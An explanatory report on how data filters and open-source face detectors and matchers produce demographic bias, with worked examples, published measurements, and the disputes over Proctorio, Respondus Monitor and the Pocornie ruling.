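The filters for harmful text removed more mentions of women, and the quality classifiers removed more mentions of men. Women made up about 21% of mentions before filtering and about 25% after the strictest quality classifier. The study covers people well known enough to have an entry in Wikidata, a public database, and it measures who is written about, which may differ from who is writing.

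### CLIP as a filter

Dataset makers filter captioned pictures with CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text. The caption is usually the alt text, a description that a web page supplies for people who cannot see the picture. CLIP turns each picture and its caption into two lists of numbers, and the similarity between the lists indicates how well the caption fits the picture. The dataset makers discard every pair that scores below a chosen threshold. The LAION datasets, which developers used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion, came from this process.

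A small difference in scores can produce a much larger difference in who remains. Suppose 90% of the pictures show a larger group and 10% show a smaller one. Each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.04, but the average is 0.22 for the larger group and 0.21 for the smaller one. The curves overlap so much that a random picture of the smaller group outscores a random picture of the larger group 43% of the time.

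| Threshold | Kept from larger group | Kept from smaller group | Smaller group's share of the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| 0.16 | 93.3% | 89.4% | 9.6% |
| 0.24 | 30.9% | 22.7% | 7.5% |
| 0.30 | 2.3% | 1.2% | 5.6% |

At a threshold of 0.24, the dataset keeps 30% of all pictures, but the smaller group loses a quarter of its share, which falls to 7.5%. A stricter threshold makes the imbalance worse, because the two groups' bell curves differ most, in proportion, at their far ends. Developers also tend to use several filters in a row. If a second filter had the same gap between groups and its scores were independent of the first's, the smaller group's share would fall further, to about 5.7%.

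In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of CLIP filtering on 12.8 million image-caption pairs from DataComp, a benchmark for methods of building datasets. They set the threshold at 0.243, which kept the top 30% of pairs. English captions passed 48% of the time, which raised their share of the data from 35.5% to roughly 57%. This is expected, since OpenAI trained CLIP on English captions. Pairs from websites in non-Western countries passed less often than those from Western countries, though the gap was smaller among English captions alone. Captions with words such as "lesbian", "gay" or "transgender" also passed less often than those with other identity words.

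Hong and colleagues used Amazon's face-analysis software to estimate the sex and age of people in about 11,000 pictures with a single face. Pictures of men outnumbered pictures of women by 42% before filtering and by 64% afterwards. The researchers call this pattern "exclusion amplification", in which a filter removes more of the groups that were already scarce. Among children and teenagers, however, girls passed the filter more often than boys.

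It didn't hold for race. The researchers grouped the same faces by similarity to photographs of people who had stated their race. The Asian group passed the filter least often, followed by the white group, although white faces were about two-thirds of the total. The Latino and Black groups passed more often than either.

Software or keyword matching guessed all of these categories, and the software makes more errors on some groups than on others. The differences in pass rates may also come from the captions. Stock-photo sites had the highest pass rates, probably because they describe their pictures carefully, so pictures of a group that appears more often on those sites would pass more often even with an unbiased filter. Whatever the reason, a group whose pictures pass less often ends up with fewer of them in the dataset.

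### What a gentler filter would cost

Developers filter training data because it works. *Joint Selection for Large-Scale Pre-Training Data via Policy Gradient-based Mask Learning* (2025) reports that two standard quality filters improved language models' results by 0.5% to 2.0% compared with plain FineWeb. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023), a research survey, reports that removing abusive text makes a model less likely to produce abuse, but worse at recognising it and at generalising.

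A quality filter does not reliably remove harmful text. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's test, the stricter quality classifier discarded 45% of all sentences but kept 69% of those that other filters had flagged as harmful. A developer who wants less abuse in the data needs a filter for abuse, and can't justify a strict quality threshold as a way to reduce it.

Some less exclusionary filtering choices reduce performance only slightly. *No Filter* (2024) compared two image models, each trained on a billion quality-filtered image-text pairs, one using English-only data and the other using global data. The global model was 2.2 percentage points more accurate on Dollar Street, a collection of household photographs, and 2.5 points more accurate on landmarks. It was 0.6 points less accurate on ImageNet and 3 to 4 points worse at matching captions to pictures in COCO. A developer whose product depends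 on English captions might reasonably choose the English-only model.

Another option is to leave the filter alone and repeat the scarce data. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025), Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues raised seven rare languages, including Swahili and Telugu, from a combined 0.8% of the training data to 1% each. The model improved in those languages and got only slightly worse in the common ones. Repeating data can't help a group whose examples a filter has removed entirely.

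A lower threshold might also preserve much of the benefit of filtering. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* found that quality classifiers help mainly by discarding the worst pages, and that the pages they keep don't especially resemble the reference texts. In the worked example, discarding only the lowest-scoring 7% of pictures barely changed the smaller group's share. But the best amount to discard depends on how much computing power the developer has, so a lenient threshold won't suit everyone.

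### Whether the models get worse

Most of these studies measured what the filters removed but not how the removal affected models trained on the remaining data. Dodge and colleagues predicted that models trained on C4 would do badly on text from and about minorities, and Hong and colleagues thought CLIP filtering might have a similar effect, but neither team trained models to find out.

Wang and colleagues trained one image model on five billion English image-text pairs selected with CLIP, a second on as many pairs selected with another classifier, and a third on an unfiltered English sample of the same size. The CLIP-filtered model did best on the usual Western-centred benchmarks. Both filtered models did worse than the unfiltered one on tests of cultural diversity, such as recognising objects and landmarks from around the world, and on fairness tests that compare accuracy across regions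 and household incomes. Because the amount of data and the language were the same, the filter is the likely cause. The results are about places and incomes, so they do not establish that the models work less well for the women or gay people whose pictures CLIP removes.

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) compared a standard language model with models trained on data filtered to remove toxic text. It measured loss, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. The standard model had almost the same loss on text about women (3.414) and men (3.412). Filtering raised the loss on everything, but more on text about women than about men, and more on text about marginalised ethnic groups than about European Americans. The loss rose most on text about Hispanic Americans, although the standard model had predicted that text better than text about any other ethnic group. This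 is direct evidence that filtering can create a gap that was not there before, but loss doesn't measure how many more mistakes a finished product would make.

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) found a similar problem with methods that make models less abusive after their initial training. The treated models became worse at understanding and continuing text in African American English. The researchers traced this to bias in the labelled examples used to teach software what counts as toxic. A developer who builds a toxicity filter from the same examples could pass that bias on to every dataset the filter cleans.

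## Face detectors and face matchers shipped with code libraries

The pretrained model in a face library is usually a file containing the numbers produced by training, but not the training pictures. A developer who loads it can't tell from the file whose faces shaped the model.

A face detector's miss rate is the share of faces it fails to find. A face matcher compares two faces and decides whether they belong to the same person. It normally works only on faces that a detector has already found.

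### How the Haar cascade finds a face

For many years, OpenCV came with a detector called a Haar cascade, which uses a method that Paul Viola and Michael Jones proposed in 2001. As Huamán explains in the OpenCV tutorial *Cascade Classifier*, the detector takes a small square of the picture, 24 by 24 pixels in the original design, and lays a pattern of white and black rectangles over it. It then subtracts the total brightness under the white rectangles from the total under the black ones. One useful pattern compares the eyes with the nose and cheeks, which are often lighter. Another compares the eyes with the bridge of the nose.

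More than 160,000 such patterns fit in the square. The training software tries each one on pictures with and without faces, finds the brightness difference that best separates the two, and keeps the most useful patterns, about 6,000 in the original detector. It gives extra weight to pictures it has classified wrongly, which helps with unusual faces only if the training set includes some.

Checking 6,000 patterns on every square would be slow, so Viola and Jones arranged them in a chain of 38 stages. The first stage has one pattern and the second has ten. The detector discards a square as soon as it fails a stage and counts it as a face only if it passes all 38. On average, the detector checks about ten patterns per square.

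The chain can also turn a small difference between groups into a large one. In a hypothetical example, suppose each stage passes 99.9% of one group's faces and 99.5% of another's, independently of the other stages. After 38 stages, the detector would miss 3.7% of the first group's faces and 17.3% of the second's. Real stages are not independent, and a real detector tries many overlapping squares, so it can miss a face in one square and find it in another.

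Low contrast can cause a miss because the patterns depend on differences in brightness. If a camera records dark skin and eyes as nearly the same shade, the difference may be too small to meet the detector's cut-off. Poor light can have the same effect on anyone, and light from one side can make a cheek darker than an eye. Better lighting would help in these cases, but the detector can still miss a well-lit face with plenty of contrast if the training set had few faces like it, because training fitted the cut-offs to other faces.

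OpenCV's example program converts each picture to grey and spreads out its brightness values to improve contrast before it runs the detector. This helps when the whole picture is dark, but it helps less with a dark face in front of a bright window, because the adjustment depends on the whole picture, not just the face.

### What has replaced it

In slides about the planned version 5 of OpenCV, Mallick (2025) listed the Haar cascade among the parts moving to a separate package of extras and recommended deep-learning detectors. OpenCV (2026) announced version 5 in June 2026. Its main package offers YuNet, a small neural network (338 kilobytes) that learns its own patterns instead of choosing from a set of rectangles.

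Wang and Feng's *DNN-based Face Detection And Recognition* reports YuNet scores of 0.830, 0.824 and 0.708 on the easy, medium and hard parts of WIDER Face, a standard test. It gives no scores by skin tone, sex or age, so a developer can't tell whether the new default has the old one's blind spots. The results of the kiosk test by Cook and colleagues are at least encouraging about newer detectors in general.

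The Haar cascade is still easy to get. A program that calls it may stop compiling under OpenCV 5, but adding the extras package fixes this, so a maintainer can update the library without changing the detector. DeepFace, a Python library for face recognition, offers nine families of detectors, including YuNet, but defaults to `opencv`, which was a Haar cascade in past versions. Developers can switch detectors by changing one word, but they need to know there is a reason to switch.

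Newer models also spread from library to library. The default face detector in LibreYOLO's *librefacerec-det* (2026) is an unmodified, renamed copy of YuNet, which the software downloads on first use. LibreYOLO made the copy in July 2026 from a version dated March 2023, although OpenCV's tutorial now uses one dated May 2026. If the later version fixed a blind spot, LibreYOLO's users wouldn't get the fix. LibreYOLO does name the original model and its training dataset, WIDER FACE, which many renamed copies might not.

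### How a matcher decides

A matcher converts each face into a list of numbers called an embedding (Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2026, *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*). To compare two faces, it measures how close their embeddings are and checks the result against a threshold. The matcher in dlib, a popular open-source library, produces 128 numbers for each face and treats two faces as the same person if the distance between their embeddings is less than 0.6. Other matchers calculate a similarity score, where a higher number means a closer match.

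A loose threshold wrongly matches more pairs of different people, while a strict one rejects more people whose two pictures look different. The false match rate, which is the share of pairs of different people that the matcher labels as the same person, can differ greatly between groups at a single threshold.

In an invented example, distances between pictures of different people follow a bell curve in each group, with an average of 0.85 in group A and 0.80 in group B. Distances between two pictures of the same person average 0.40 in both groups. The standard deviation is 0.08 in every case.

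| Threshold | Strangers matched in group A | Strangers matched in group B | Same-person pairs rejected in either group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1 in 1,125 | 1 in 161 | 0.6% |
| 0.55 | 1 in 11,300 | 1 in 1,125 | 3.0% |

The averages differ by only 0.05, but at the default threshold of 0.60, strangers in group B match seven times as often as strangers in group A. If the police searched for someone among 1,000 other people from the same group, they could expect about one false match in group A and six in group B. A threshold of 0.55 gives group B the false match rate that group A had at 0.60, but the matcher then rejects five times as many genuine pairs. Group B's rate is also still ten times as high as group A's, so a stricter threshold reduces false matches without making the groups more equal.

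### Where the default thresholds come from

Davis King, dlib's creator, described its matcher in the blog post *High Quality Face Recognition with Deep Metric Learning* (2017). King trained it on about three million pictures of 7,485 people. About half the pictures came from two existing face datasets, and King collected the rest from the web. The matcher's 0.6 threshold comes from the training method, which was designed to fit each person's pictures into a separate ball of radius 0.6. With that threshold, the matcher was right on 99.38% of pairs in Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), the celebrity benchmark.

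A user who had tested 200 people reported in the comments that the matcher did a poor job of telling African Americans aged 25 to 40 apart. King replied that both the training data and LFW were "definitely biased towards white guys", and that an effort to collect more pictures of other people had only partly fixed it. The same user got better results with a threshold of 0.45. King agreed that different uses would probably need different thresholds, but his advice is in a comment thread hundreds of messages long, and few developers who install the library will read it.

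Many developers use dlib's matcher through face_recognition, a simpler Python library by Adam Geitgey that keeps the default threshold of 0.6. Its documentation is more open about the problem. *Recognize faces from Python or from the command line* warns that the model was trained on adults and easily mixes up children at the default threshold. *Face Recognition Accuracy Problems* (Geitgey, 2018) confirms that accuracy is lower for Asian people and attributes this to training on pictures of celebrities and others taken from websites. Geitgey suggests a threshold of 0.5 for anyone who gets too many false matches. Retraining is impractical for most users because it takes millions of pictures, and a few thousand extra ones "won't really help".

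One developer trained a replacement for dlib's face matcher on 6.5 million pictures, about 47% of them of Japanese people, according to *dlib に 私の顔認証モデルが採用された* ("dlib has adopted my face recognition model"), a post on the Japanese programming site Qiita. The post calls the original matcher practically useless for Japanese faces but gives no error rates. dlib added the new model in May 2024. Using it requires changing only a file name, but dlib's own example still loads the original.

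DeepFace offers several matchers, each with its own threshold. *Deep Face Recognition with ArcFace in Keras and Python* (2020), by the library's creator, describes setting the threshold for one of them, ArcFace, with 276 pairs of pictures from the library's own software tests. Only 37 pairs showed the same person, and the other 239 are too few to measure a low false match rate. Even if the matcher had made no errors on those 239, its true false match rate could have been as high as about 1.2%. Separate estimates for several ethnic groups would have been much rougher, because each would have used only a fraction of the pairs.

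OpenCV's face matcher, SFace, has a default similarity threshold of 0.363. Wang and Feng list the best threshold for each of five test sets, and the default is the one for Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW). The best thresholds for the other four range from 0.340 down to 0.212, the lowest being for a test that compares front views with profiles. A product that has to recognise people from the side would therefore reject many genuine pairs at the default. The thresholds differ because of the pictures as well as the people, but a default tuned on LFW suits a set of mostly white, mostly male celebrities. LFW carries its creators' warning that it represents many groups poorly.

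InsightFace, a collection of newer face models, can also become a default without the developer choosing it. Since version 3.0, the Python library face-engine has used a newer detector and an ArcFace matcher instead of dlib's models on any computer that has InsightFace. The same program may therefore make different errors on two computers. face-engine's comparison function returns a similarity score with no threshold, so the developer has to decide which scores count as a match. The documentation for another copy of ArcFace, OpenVINO's *face-recognition-resnet100-arcface-onnx*, gives only one accuracy figure, 99.68% on LFW. LFW's usual test has 6,000 pairs, so the model made about 19 errors, too few to show much about any group.

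### How large the gaps are

Bultygov, Seliutin and colleagues (2026), in *DenseFace*, tested four strong open-source matchers on Racial Faces in the Wild (RFW), a test set with four groups. They compared every pair of pictures within each group, including about 50 million pairs of strangers per group. They gave each matcher a single threshold, set so that its false match rate for white people was 1 in 1,000. The table shows how many times higher the rate was for the other groups.

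| Matcher and training set | African | Asian | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|
| CosFace, 50 layers, Glint360K | 8.8 | 7.7 | 6.0 |
| AdaFace, 50 layers, WebFace4M | 7.7 | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| AdaFace, 100 layers, WebFace4M | 8.0 | 5.6 | 5.9 |
| AdaFace, 100 layers, WebFace12M | 6.7 | 4.8 | 5.4 |

On a second test set, three matchers had rates between 2.7 and 10 times the white rate. These gaps are as large as the one in the invented example.

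The gaps almost disappear if each group gets its own threshold. When Bultygov and colleagues set the false match rate to 1 in 1,000 separately for each group, the strongest matcher correctly accepted 99.8% of same-person pairs for white people and at least 99.4% for every other group. The matcher evidently distinguishes people nearly equally well in every group, but it gives higher similarity scores to pairs of different people in some groups, so a threshold that suits white faces is too loose for those groups.

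Many published tests miss this. Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues (2026) note in *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* that most researchers still report accuracy using the best threshold for each group. Products usually apply one threshold to everyone, and the international standard for these tests recommends measuring accuracy that way. With a separate threshold for each group, the CosFace matcher scored between 98.1% and 99.5% for all four groups, so a buyer would have little reason to expect a ninefold difference in false matches.

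RFW has its own weaknesses. Its pictures come from MS-Celeb-1M, the celebrity dataset that Microsoft withdrew in 2019. It sorts people into four broad racial groups and doesn't record their sex. Bultygov and colleagues found signs in another dataset that women's embeddings lie closer together than men's. This would tend to produce more false matches between women, but they report false match rates only by race. Race is also a poor substitute for skin tone, which varies widely among, for example, the people RFW labels Indian.

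Some developers may skip dedicated matchers and ask a general-purpose AI model whether two pictures show the same person. *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition* (Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2025) tested eight small open models on RFW, and all were most accurate on white faces. One of them, Qwen2-VL-7B, was right on 76.7% of white pairs and 60.4% of African pairs, where guessing would get 50%. A dedicated matcher got at least 97.7% in every group.

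The pattern changed when Öztürk and colleagues used a different benchmark, IJB-C, which usually has more pictures of each person. White people had the highest error rate in five of the eight models that produced usable scores. The researchers also point out that a model can look fair because it is equally bad for everyone, so a small gap is good only if the error rates are low.

### Correcting a matcher without retraining it

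A developer could give each group its own threshold, but the software would then have to know or guess each user's ethnic group. Linghu and colleagues point out that many methods that adjust the scores instead need the same information. If the software guessed wrong, it would apply the wrong threshold, and many people would object to a security system that classified them by race.

DenseFace, proposed by Bultygov and colleagues, avoids this by measuring how crowded the space around each face is. If many other people have similar embeddings, a high similarity score is weaker evidence that two pictures show the same person. The researchers built a reference set of 54,000 people, with equal numbers from four racial groups and both sexes. For each new face, DenseFace finds the 128 most similar people in this set, uses them to estimate how crowded the region is, and lowers the score for faces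 in crowded regions. It needs no label for the new face and does not change the original matcher.

With DenseFace, the false match rates for the three non-white groups on RFW fell from between 4.8 and 8.8 times the white rate to between 0.4 and 1.7 times, while accuracy stayed about the same. The correction sometimes reversed the gap. With CosFace, two white strangers became more than twice as likely to be falsely matched as two Asian strangers. On the second test set, one 3.1-fold gap remained after the correction.

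The results depend heavily on the number of neighbours. With 10 neighbours, the false match rate for African faces fell to about 3% of the rate for white faces, while with 1,024 it was still more than four times the white rate. The researchers compared these settings on the test set they used for their main results, so part of the near-equality may come from picking the setting that worked best on that set. A company that adopted the method would need to test it on its own users.

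The reference set also has to include enough people from each group. Bultygov and colleagues found that balancing it by race and sex "drastically" reduced the bias of an earlier method, while an unbalanced set had done little to reduce it. The correction could hardly work for a company that built the reference set from its own mostly white customers. The researchers used automatic classifiers to assign people to groups, and classifier errors could unbalance the set without anyone noticing.

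Searching the reference set raised the time to process a face from about 18 to 103 milliseconds, but a small extra network that predicts the crowding directly added less than 2% to the processing time and reduced the gaps further in most cases. The researchers also rebuilt two rival corrections and ran them on one matcher. One barely changed the gaps, and the other reduced the African rate from 6.7 to 4.0 times the white rate, compared with 1.7 for DenseFace. An outside comparison would be more convincing, because the researchers who rebuilt the rivals also developed DenseFace.

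### Training data, design and picture quality

The best evidence that training data matters comes from two matchers in Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel's test that use the same type of network. The one trained on celebrity photographs was most accurate on white faces (99.3%) and least accurate on Asian faces (97.7%). The one trained on computer-generated faces was most accurate on African faces (88.3%) and least accurate on Indian faces (78.0%). The training methods may have differed in other ways too, but the type of network alone can't explain why the two matchers did best and worst on different groups.

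Training on equal numbers of people from each group is not enough to close the gap, however. Bultygov and colleagues trained a CosFace matcher on a dataset balanced across the four groups. Its false match rate was still 1.7 times as high for Asian faces as for white faces, 4.0 times as high for Indian faces and 6.2 times as high for African faces. Linghu and colleagues also found that balancing alone did not produce the fairest matcher. They got better results by adding a training step that pushes apart the embeddings of different people, including a version that focuses on the most similar people within each group. This suggests that how a matcher learns to separate lookalikes matters as well as who is in the data.

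The network's design may also contribute to bias. According to Bultygov and colleagues, Dooley and colleagues (2023) investigated which design choices produce bias and used an automated search to find fairer networks. Making a network bigger doesn't seem to be enough to reduce bias. In the table of false match rates, going from 50 to 100 layers with the same training data barely changed the gaps, and in no consistent direction, while going from WebFace4M to the larger WebFace12M narrowed all three.

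Cameras and lighting matter most where the model is already weak. The older OpenCV detector had trouble with the kiosk pictures in Cook and colleagues' test, but the newer one did not. A company with a weak detector could improve the lighting, but replacing the detector would probably be cheaper.

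## A disputed case: an open-source face detector in exam software

Proctorio sells software that watches students through their webcams while they take exams at home. The software runs as a Chrome extension and, among other things, checks that a face is in front of the camera. Universities adopted such programs during the pandemic, and many still use them. In July 2026, Instructure's *Welcome Proctorio to the On-Demand Training Services Portal!* (2026) announced a Proctorio training course for users of Canvas, Instructure's online teaching platform.

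Students of colour had long complained that exam software could not find their faces. Proctorio, which makes such software, said it had heard of "fewer than five" cases in which race caused a problem. Lucy Satheesan, a student at a college that used Proctorio, doubted this and looked at the code of its browser extension.

### The files in the extension

*Proctorio Is Using Racist Algorithms to Detect Faces*, an April 2021 news report by Motherboard, said that Proctorio's face-detection files had the same names as files OpenCV publishes and gave the same results as OpenCV's models on the same set of faces. A security researcher whom Motherboard consulted repeated the analysis and agreed. Proctorio's website advertised "proprietary facial detection". When Motherboard asked whether the company used OpenCV's models, a spokesperson sent a link to a page of software licences, which included OpenCV's.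 The company did not say whether it had fine-tuned the models.

Satheesan could look at the files only because Proctorio's face detection runs on the student's computer, which needs a copy of the models. The detection has to run there because the company encrypts recordings so that it cannot view them on its own servers.

She then tested the models on nearly 11,000 faces from FairFace, a collection of photographs labeled by race. According to an account in the AI Incident Database, she ran OpenCV itself on the photographs, so the results apply to the component and not the finished product.

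| Group in the photograph | Images in which the models missed the face |
|---|---|
| Black | 57% |
| Middle Eastern | 41% |
| White | 40% |
| East Asian | 37% |
| Southeast Asian or Indian | 35% |
| Latino | 33% |

Chance can't explain the 17-point gap between Black and white faces, because even with only 1,000 photographs from each group, the margin of error on the difference would be about 4 points. But the models did slightly better on three of the other groups than on white faces. The five non-white rates average 40.6%, so a test with roughly equal numbers from each group that compared white faces with all others combined would have shown almost no difference.

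A 40% miss rate on white faces means the photographs were hard for the detector. The older OpenCV detector in Cook and colleagues' test missed about 8% of faces, even in the difficult kiosk pictures. The 57% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often a Black student would have trouble in an exam. Hard photographs would explain the gap between the groups only if the photographs of Black people were harder, for example because more of them were badly lit or taken from the side. In one picture Motherboard printed, the models found a white woman's face but missed the face of the Black woman next to her, who was in nearly the same pose. This is evidence against that explanation, but results from many such pairs would be much stronger evidence.

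### Proctorio's answer

Proctorio replied in two blog posts in July 2023, which it updated that October. The first, *Setting the Record Straight* on OpenCV, says that the company chose OpenCV ten years earlier because it was the most lightweight software for Haar-based face detection and for finding the edges of objects. Proctorio says that it includes OpenCV's default models alongside its own and runs both on the same images to measure how much better its own are. It trained its own models on webcam images, using datasets divided into equal groups by perceived gender, skin tone and age. The post concedes that the default models "might have bias in them".

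Proctorio says the files that outsiders tested were either decoys, which it calls "honeytrap" files, or outdated models from discredited sources. It says they are "most certainly not ones we use today" with its five million weekly users, and that it has since removed the decoys from the extension.

If the files were decoys, Satheesan's test revealed nothing about the product. If they were outdated, students may well have taken exams with them, and a statement about the models used in 2023 doesn't establish which ones were used in 2021. If Proctorio bundled the default models with its own, that would also explain the matching names and results, even if the software never relied on the defaults during an exam. Satheesan established that OpenCV's models were in the package and that they missed Black faces more often. To show that the software used those models in exams, someone would have had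 to monitor the extension during an exam and record which model it ran.

The second post, also titled *Setting the Record Straight*, is about FairFace. Proctorio objects that the collection includes children, cartoons, photographs of photographs, pictures with replaced backgrounds, people hiding their faces and partial side views, and that none of the images came from a webcam. It also says that Satheesan and a co-author have themselves called the work flawed. The objection to the images is a good reason to doubt the size of the miss rates, since exam software doesn't need to detect cartoon faces. It is a weaker reason to doubt the gap, because unsuitable pictures could produce it only if they were more common among the Black faces. Rerunning the test without those pictures would have been an easy way to check.

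Proctorio also says that it has used outside auditors since 2019 and that they "found no measurable bias" in its face-detection models. Only current and prospective customers can read the audit reports. How much the finding means depends on whom the auditors tested and how many people they tested. Suppose a detector missed 2% of light-skinned people and 4% of dark-skinned people, and an auditor tested 200 of each. The expected result would be 4 misses in the first group and 8 in the second. That difference could easily be due to chance, so the auditor could truthfully report no significant bias even though the detector missed dark-skinned people twice as often.

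VPN Guide's *RTL News* (2023) reports that Proctorio refused to show its audit to the Dutch news organisation RTL Nieuws, which then ran its own test. The test found that Proctorio's face detection worked significantly less well on Black faces, and three academics who saw the results agreed. Proctorio again replied that none of the pictures came from a webcam. The test makes the finding about photographs more credible, but like Satheesan's, it is weaker evidence of how the software performs in exams.

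### From one photograph to a video

A detector has only one chance to find a face in a photograph, but many in a webcam feed. Suppose the software raises an alarm only after missing a face in ten frames in a row, and each miss is independent. With a miss rate of 57%, the probability of ten misses in a row is 0.57¹⁰, or 0.36%. With a miss rate of 40%, it is 0.40¹⁰, or 0.01%. Almost everyone would avoid the alarm, which supports Proctorio's case. But Satheesan's case is supported too, because the group with the higher miss rate would set off the alarm about 35 times as often.

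Real frames are not independent, because they show the same person in the same chair under the same lamp. Ten consecutive frames may cover less than a second, so if the light is too poor for the detector in the first, it is probably still too poor in the tenth.

In all three possibilities in the table, the average miss rate is 57% for the first group and 40% for the second. In the middle row, the detector misses 95% of frames in hard exam sessions and 19% in easy ones. Half of the first group's sessions are hard, compared with about 28% of the second group's.

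| How alike the frames are | Ten misses in a row, 57% group | Ten misses in a row, 40% group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.36% | 0.01% | 35 |
| Some sessions hard, others easy | 30% | 17% | 1.8 |
| All ten frames the same | 57% | 40% | 1.4 |

When the frames are more alike, far more people in both groups set off the alarm, but the ratio between the groups shrinks. Waiting also stops helping, so a student in a hard session has to change something, such as the lamp or the position of the chair. Nobody can tell from a test on single photographs which row is closest to a real exam, so recordings of exams are better evidence.

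### What happened in real exams

Researchers at the University of Louisville had such recordings, though from a different product. The peer-reviewed study *Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software* (2022) examined Respondus Monitor, which the university used in autumn 2020. The program flags events such as a missing face, a second person or a lost internet connection, and rates each student as a low, medium or high priority for instructor review. The researchers collected its reports on about 357 students from one exam in each of four large science courses.

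The researchers judged skin tone from the photograph each student took at the start of the exam. Two raters chose the same one of six categories for only 47% of a sample of 40 students, but were within one category of each other for 97.5%. They therefore merged the six categories into three.

| Average per student | Darker (41 students) | Medium (187) | Lighter (129) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of exam with face detected | 78% | 87% | 92% |
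| "Missing from frame" flags | 4.79 | 1.39 | 0.83 |
| All flags | 6.07 | 1.91 | 1.19 |
| Share of exam flagged | 7.64% | 3.33% | 1.56% |

Students with darker skin had on average 4.88 more flags than students with lighter skin, and about four-fifths of that difference came from "missing from frame" flags, which the software raised when it could not find a face. The software failed to detect darker-skinned students' faces for 22% of the exam, a little under three times the 8% for lighter-skinned students, but it flagged darker-skinned students as missing almost six times as often. This larger gap in flags would be expected if a flag requires several missed frames in a row, but Respondus keeps its method secret and there may be another reason.

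Darker-skinned students were also more likely to get a medium or high priority for review. An instructor who opened the report would therefore see more of them near the top of the list of possible cheats.

The researchers watched the 298 videos that were still available to see whether the students' behaviour explained the flags. They found no significant differences by skin tone in suspicious behaviour, noise, or how often students covered their faces or left the frame. Only 12 videos showed possible cheating. None of the 12 were of Black students, and the software had given 8 of them a low priority. Twelve videos are too few for a good estimate of accuracy, but the flags don't seem to have been very useful for detecting cheating.

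Lighting is harder to rule out as an explanation, because students with darker or medium skin were somewhat more likely to have the light behind them or to one side, which makes a face harder to detect. The researchers thought this difference was too small to explain the gap in detection. They also found no significant difference in lighting between racial groups, even though the software detected Black students' faces less than white students'. But they did not test students of different skin tones under the same lighting, so the study can't separate the effect of the detector from the effect of the lighting. The distinction may not matter much to a student who gets extra flags, since the software has to work in ordinary bedrooms.

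Sex alone made little difference, except that the software detected men's faces slightly less often. Women with darker skin had 5.6 times as many flags as women with lighter skin. The researchers concluded that darker-skinned women faced the greatest bias, much more than darker-skinned men, but the evidence for that comparison is thin. The software detected the faces of the 24 darker-skinned women for 78% of the exam and those of the 17 darker-skinned men for 81%. The result for the men wasn't statistically significant, but with so few of them, the study could have missed a real problem.

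The study answers Proctorio's objection about unrealistic pictures, because it uses real students, webcams and exams. It provides no evidence about Proctorio's own models, and it does not identify the detector inside Respondus Monitor, so it is unclear whether the fault came from an open-source component. It also describes software from 2020. Respondus Monitor is now a component of other products. UWorld (2026) announced in October that it had added the program to its learning platform for nursing schools, whose staff are one step further removed from whoever trained the face detector.

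### The Pocornie case

Robin Pocornie, a master's student in bioinformatics at Vrije Universiteit (VU) Amsterdam, took her exams through Proctorio in 2020–21. The software repeatedly showed her the messages "face not found" and "room too dark", and several times it removed her during an exam and she had to log in again. According to her complaint, as described in NL Times' *Anti-cheating software was not biased against VU student's skin color* (2023), it recognised her only after she pointed an extra light at her face.

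The university denied that her skin colour was the cause. It said that other students had trouble logging in too, and that Proctorio had reported that an outside investigation found no problems. Pocornie took the case to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights with the help of the Racism and Technology Center, a Dutch campaign group. The institute rules on discrimination complaints, but its rulings are not binding. It cannot impose a fine or award damages, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software could be racist, says human rights institute* (2022).

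In December 2022, the institute made an interim finding in her favour. Its press release, *First time presumption of algorithmic discrimination successfully substantiated* (Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, 2022), sets out the reasoning. Both sides agreed that the software had caused her problems on several occasions, and academic research showed that face detection generally works less well on darker skin. Pocornie could not effectively examine the software herself, and in similar cases the Court of Justice of the European Union had allowed people in that position to rely on general evidence. The institute decided that these facts together were enough for a presumption of discrimination, so the university now had to prove that the software had not discriminated.

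The university had not yet done so. The outside investigation was not public, and the university's own figures did not properly compare Pocornie with other students. The institute gave it ten weeks to produce better evidence. According to the institute, this was the first time anyone had established a presumption of discrimination by an algorithm.

The final ruling, on 17 October 2023, instead found no discrimination. Times Higher Education's *University's use of online proctor in exams 'not discriminatory'* (2023) quotes the institute's conclusion that Pocornie had no more problems than other students and that her skin colour had not caused the ones she had. The institute attributed one slow login and a restart to other things, "such as a poor internet connection or wearing glasses", but added that Proctorio or similar software might still discriminate in other situations.

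Proctorio's *Response to RTL Nieuws* says that Pocornie took 15 exams and passed the webcam check within a minute in all but one, where it took two minutes. The response also says that she and a Proctorio agent concluded in a chat at the time that her glasses were the problem, and that she got through after adjusting or removing them. Proctorio says that lighting affects everyone, whatever their skin colour.

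The login times are good evidence that Pocornie was not shut out for long. They are weaker evidence that the detector worked equally well for her, because a student who has learned to shine a lamp in her face can log in quickly. "I had to take my exams with a light in my face", she said after the ruling, while her white fellow students did not. The login times also don't cover the rest of the exam. Even if her glasses contributed to the problem, skin colour could also have been a cause, because a little glare may make a detector lose a face it barely recognises but not one it finds easily. Nobody published a test of whether that happened here, though it would have been simple to have Pocornie and several lighter-skinned students take turns in the same room, with and without glasses and the lamp.

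The digital rights group Bits of Freedom had analysed the university's statistical report, written by one of the university's own professors, and argued that it did not prove the software was free of discrimination. Bits of Freedom's *Monthly update on human rights & tech* (2023) also criticises the institute for judging Pocornie's case in isolation instead of examining how the software performs in general. That limit was reasonable for a ruling about one student, but it left the dispute over Proctorio's detector unresolved.

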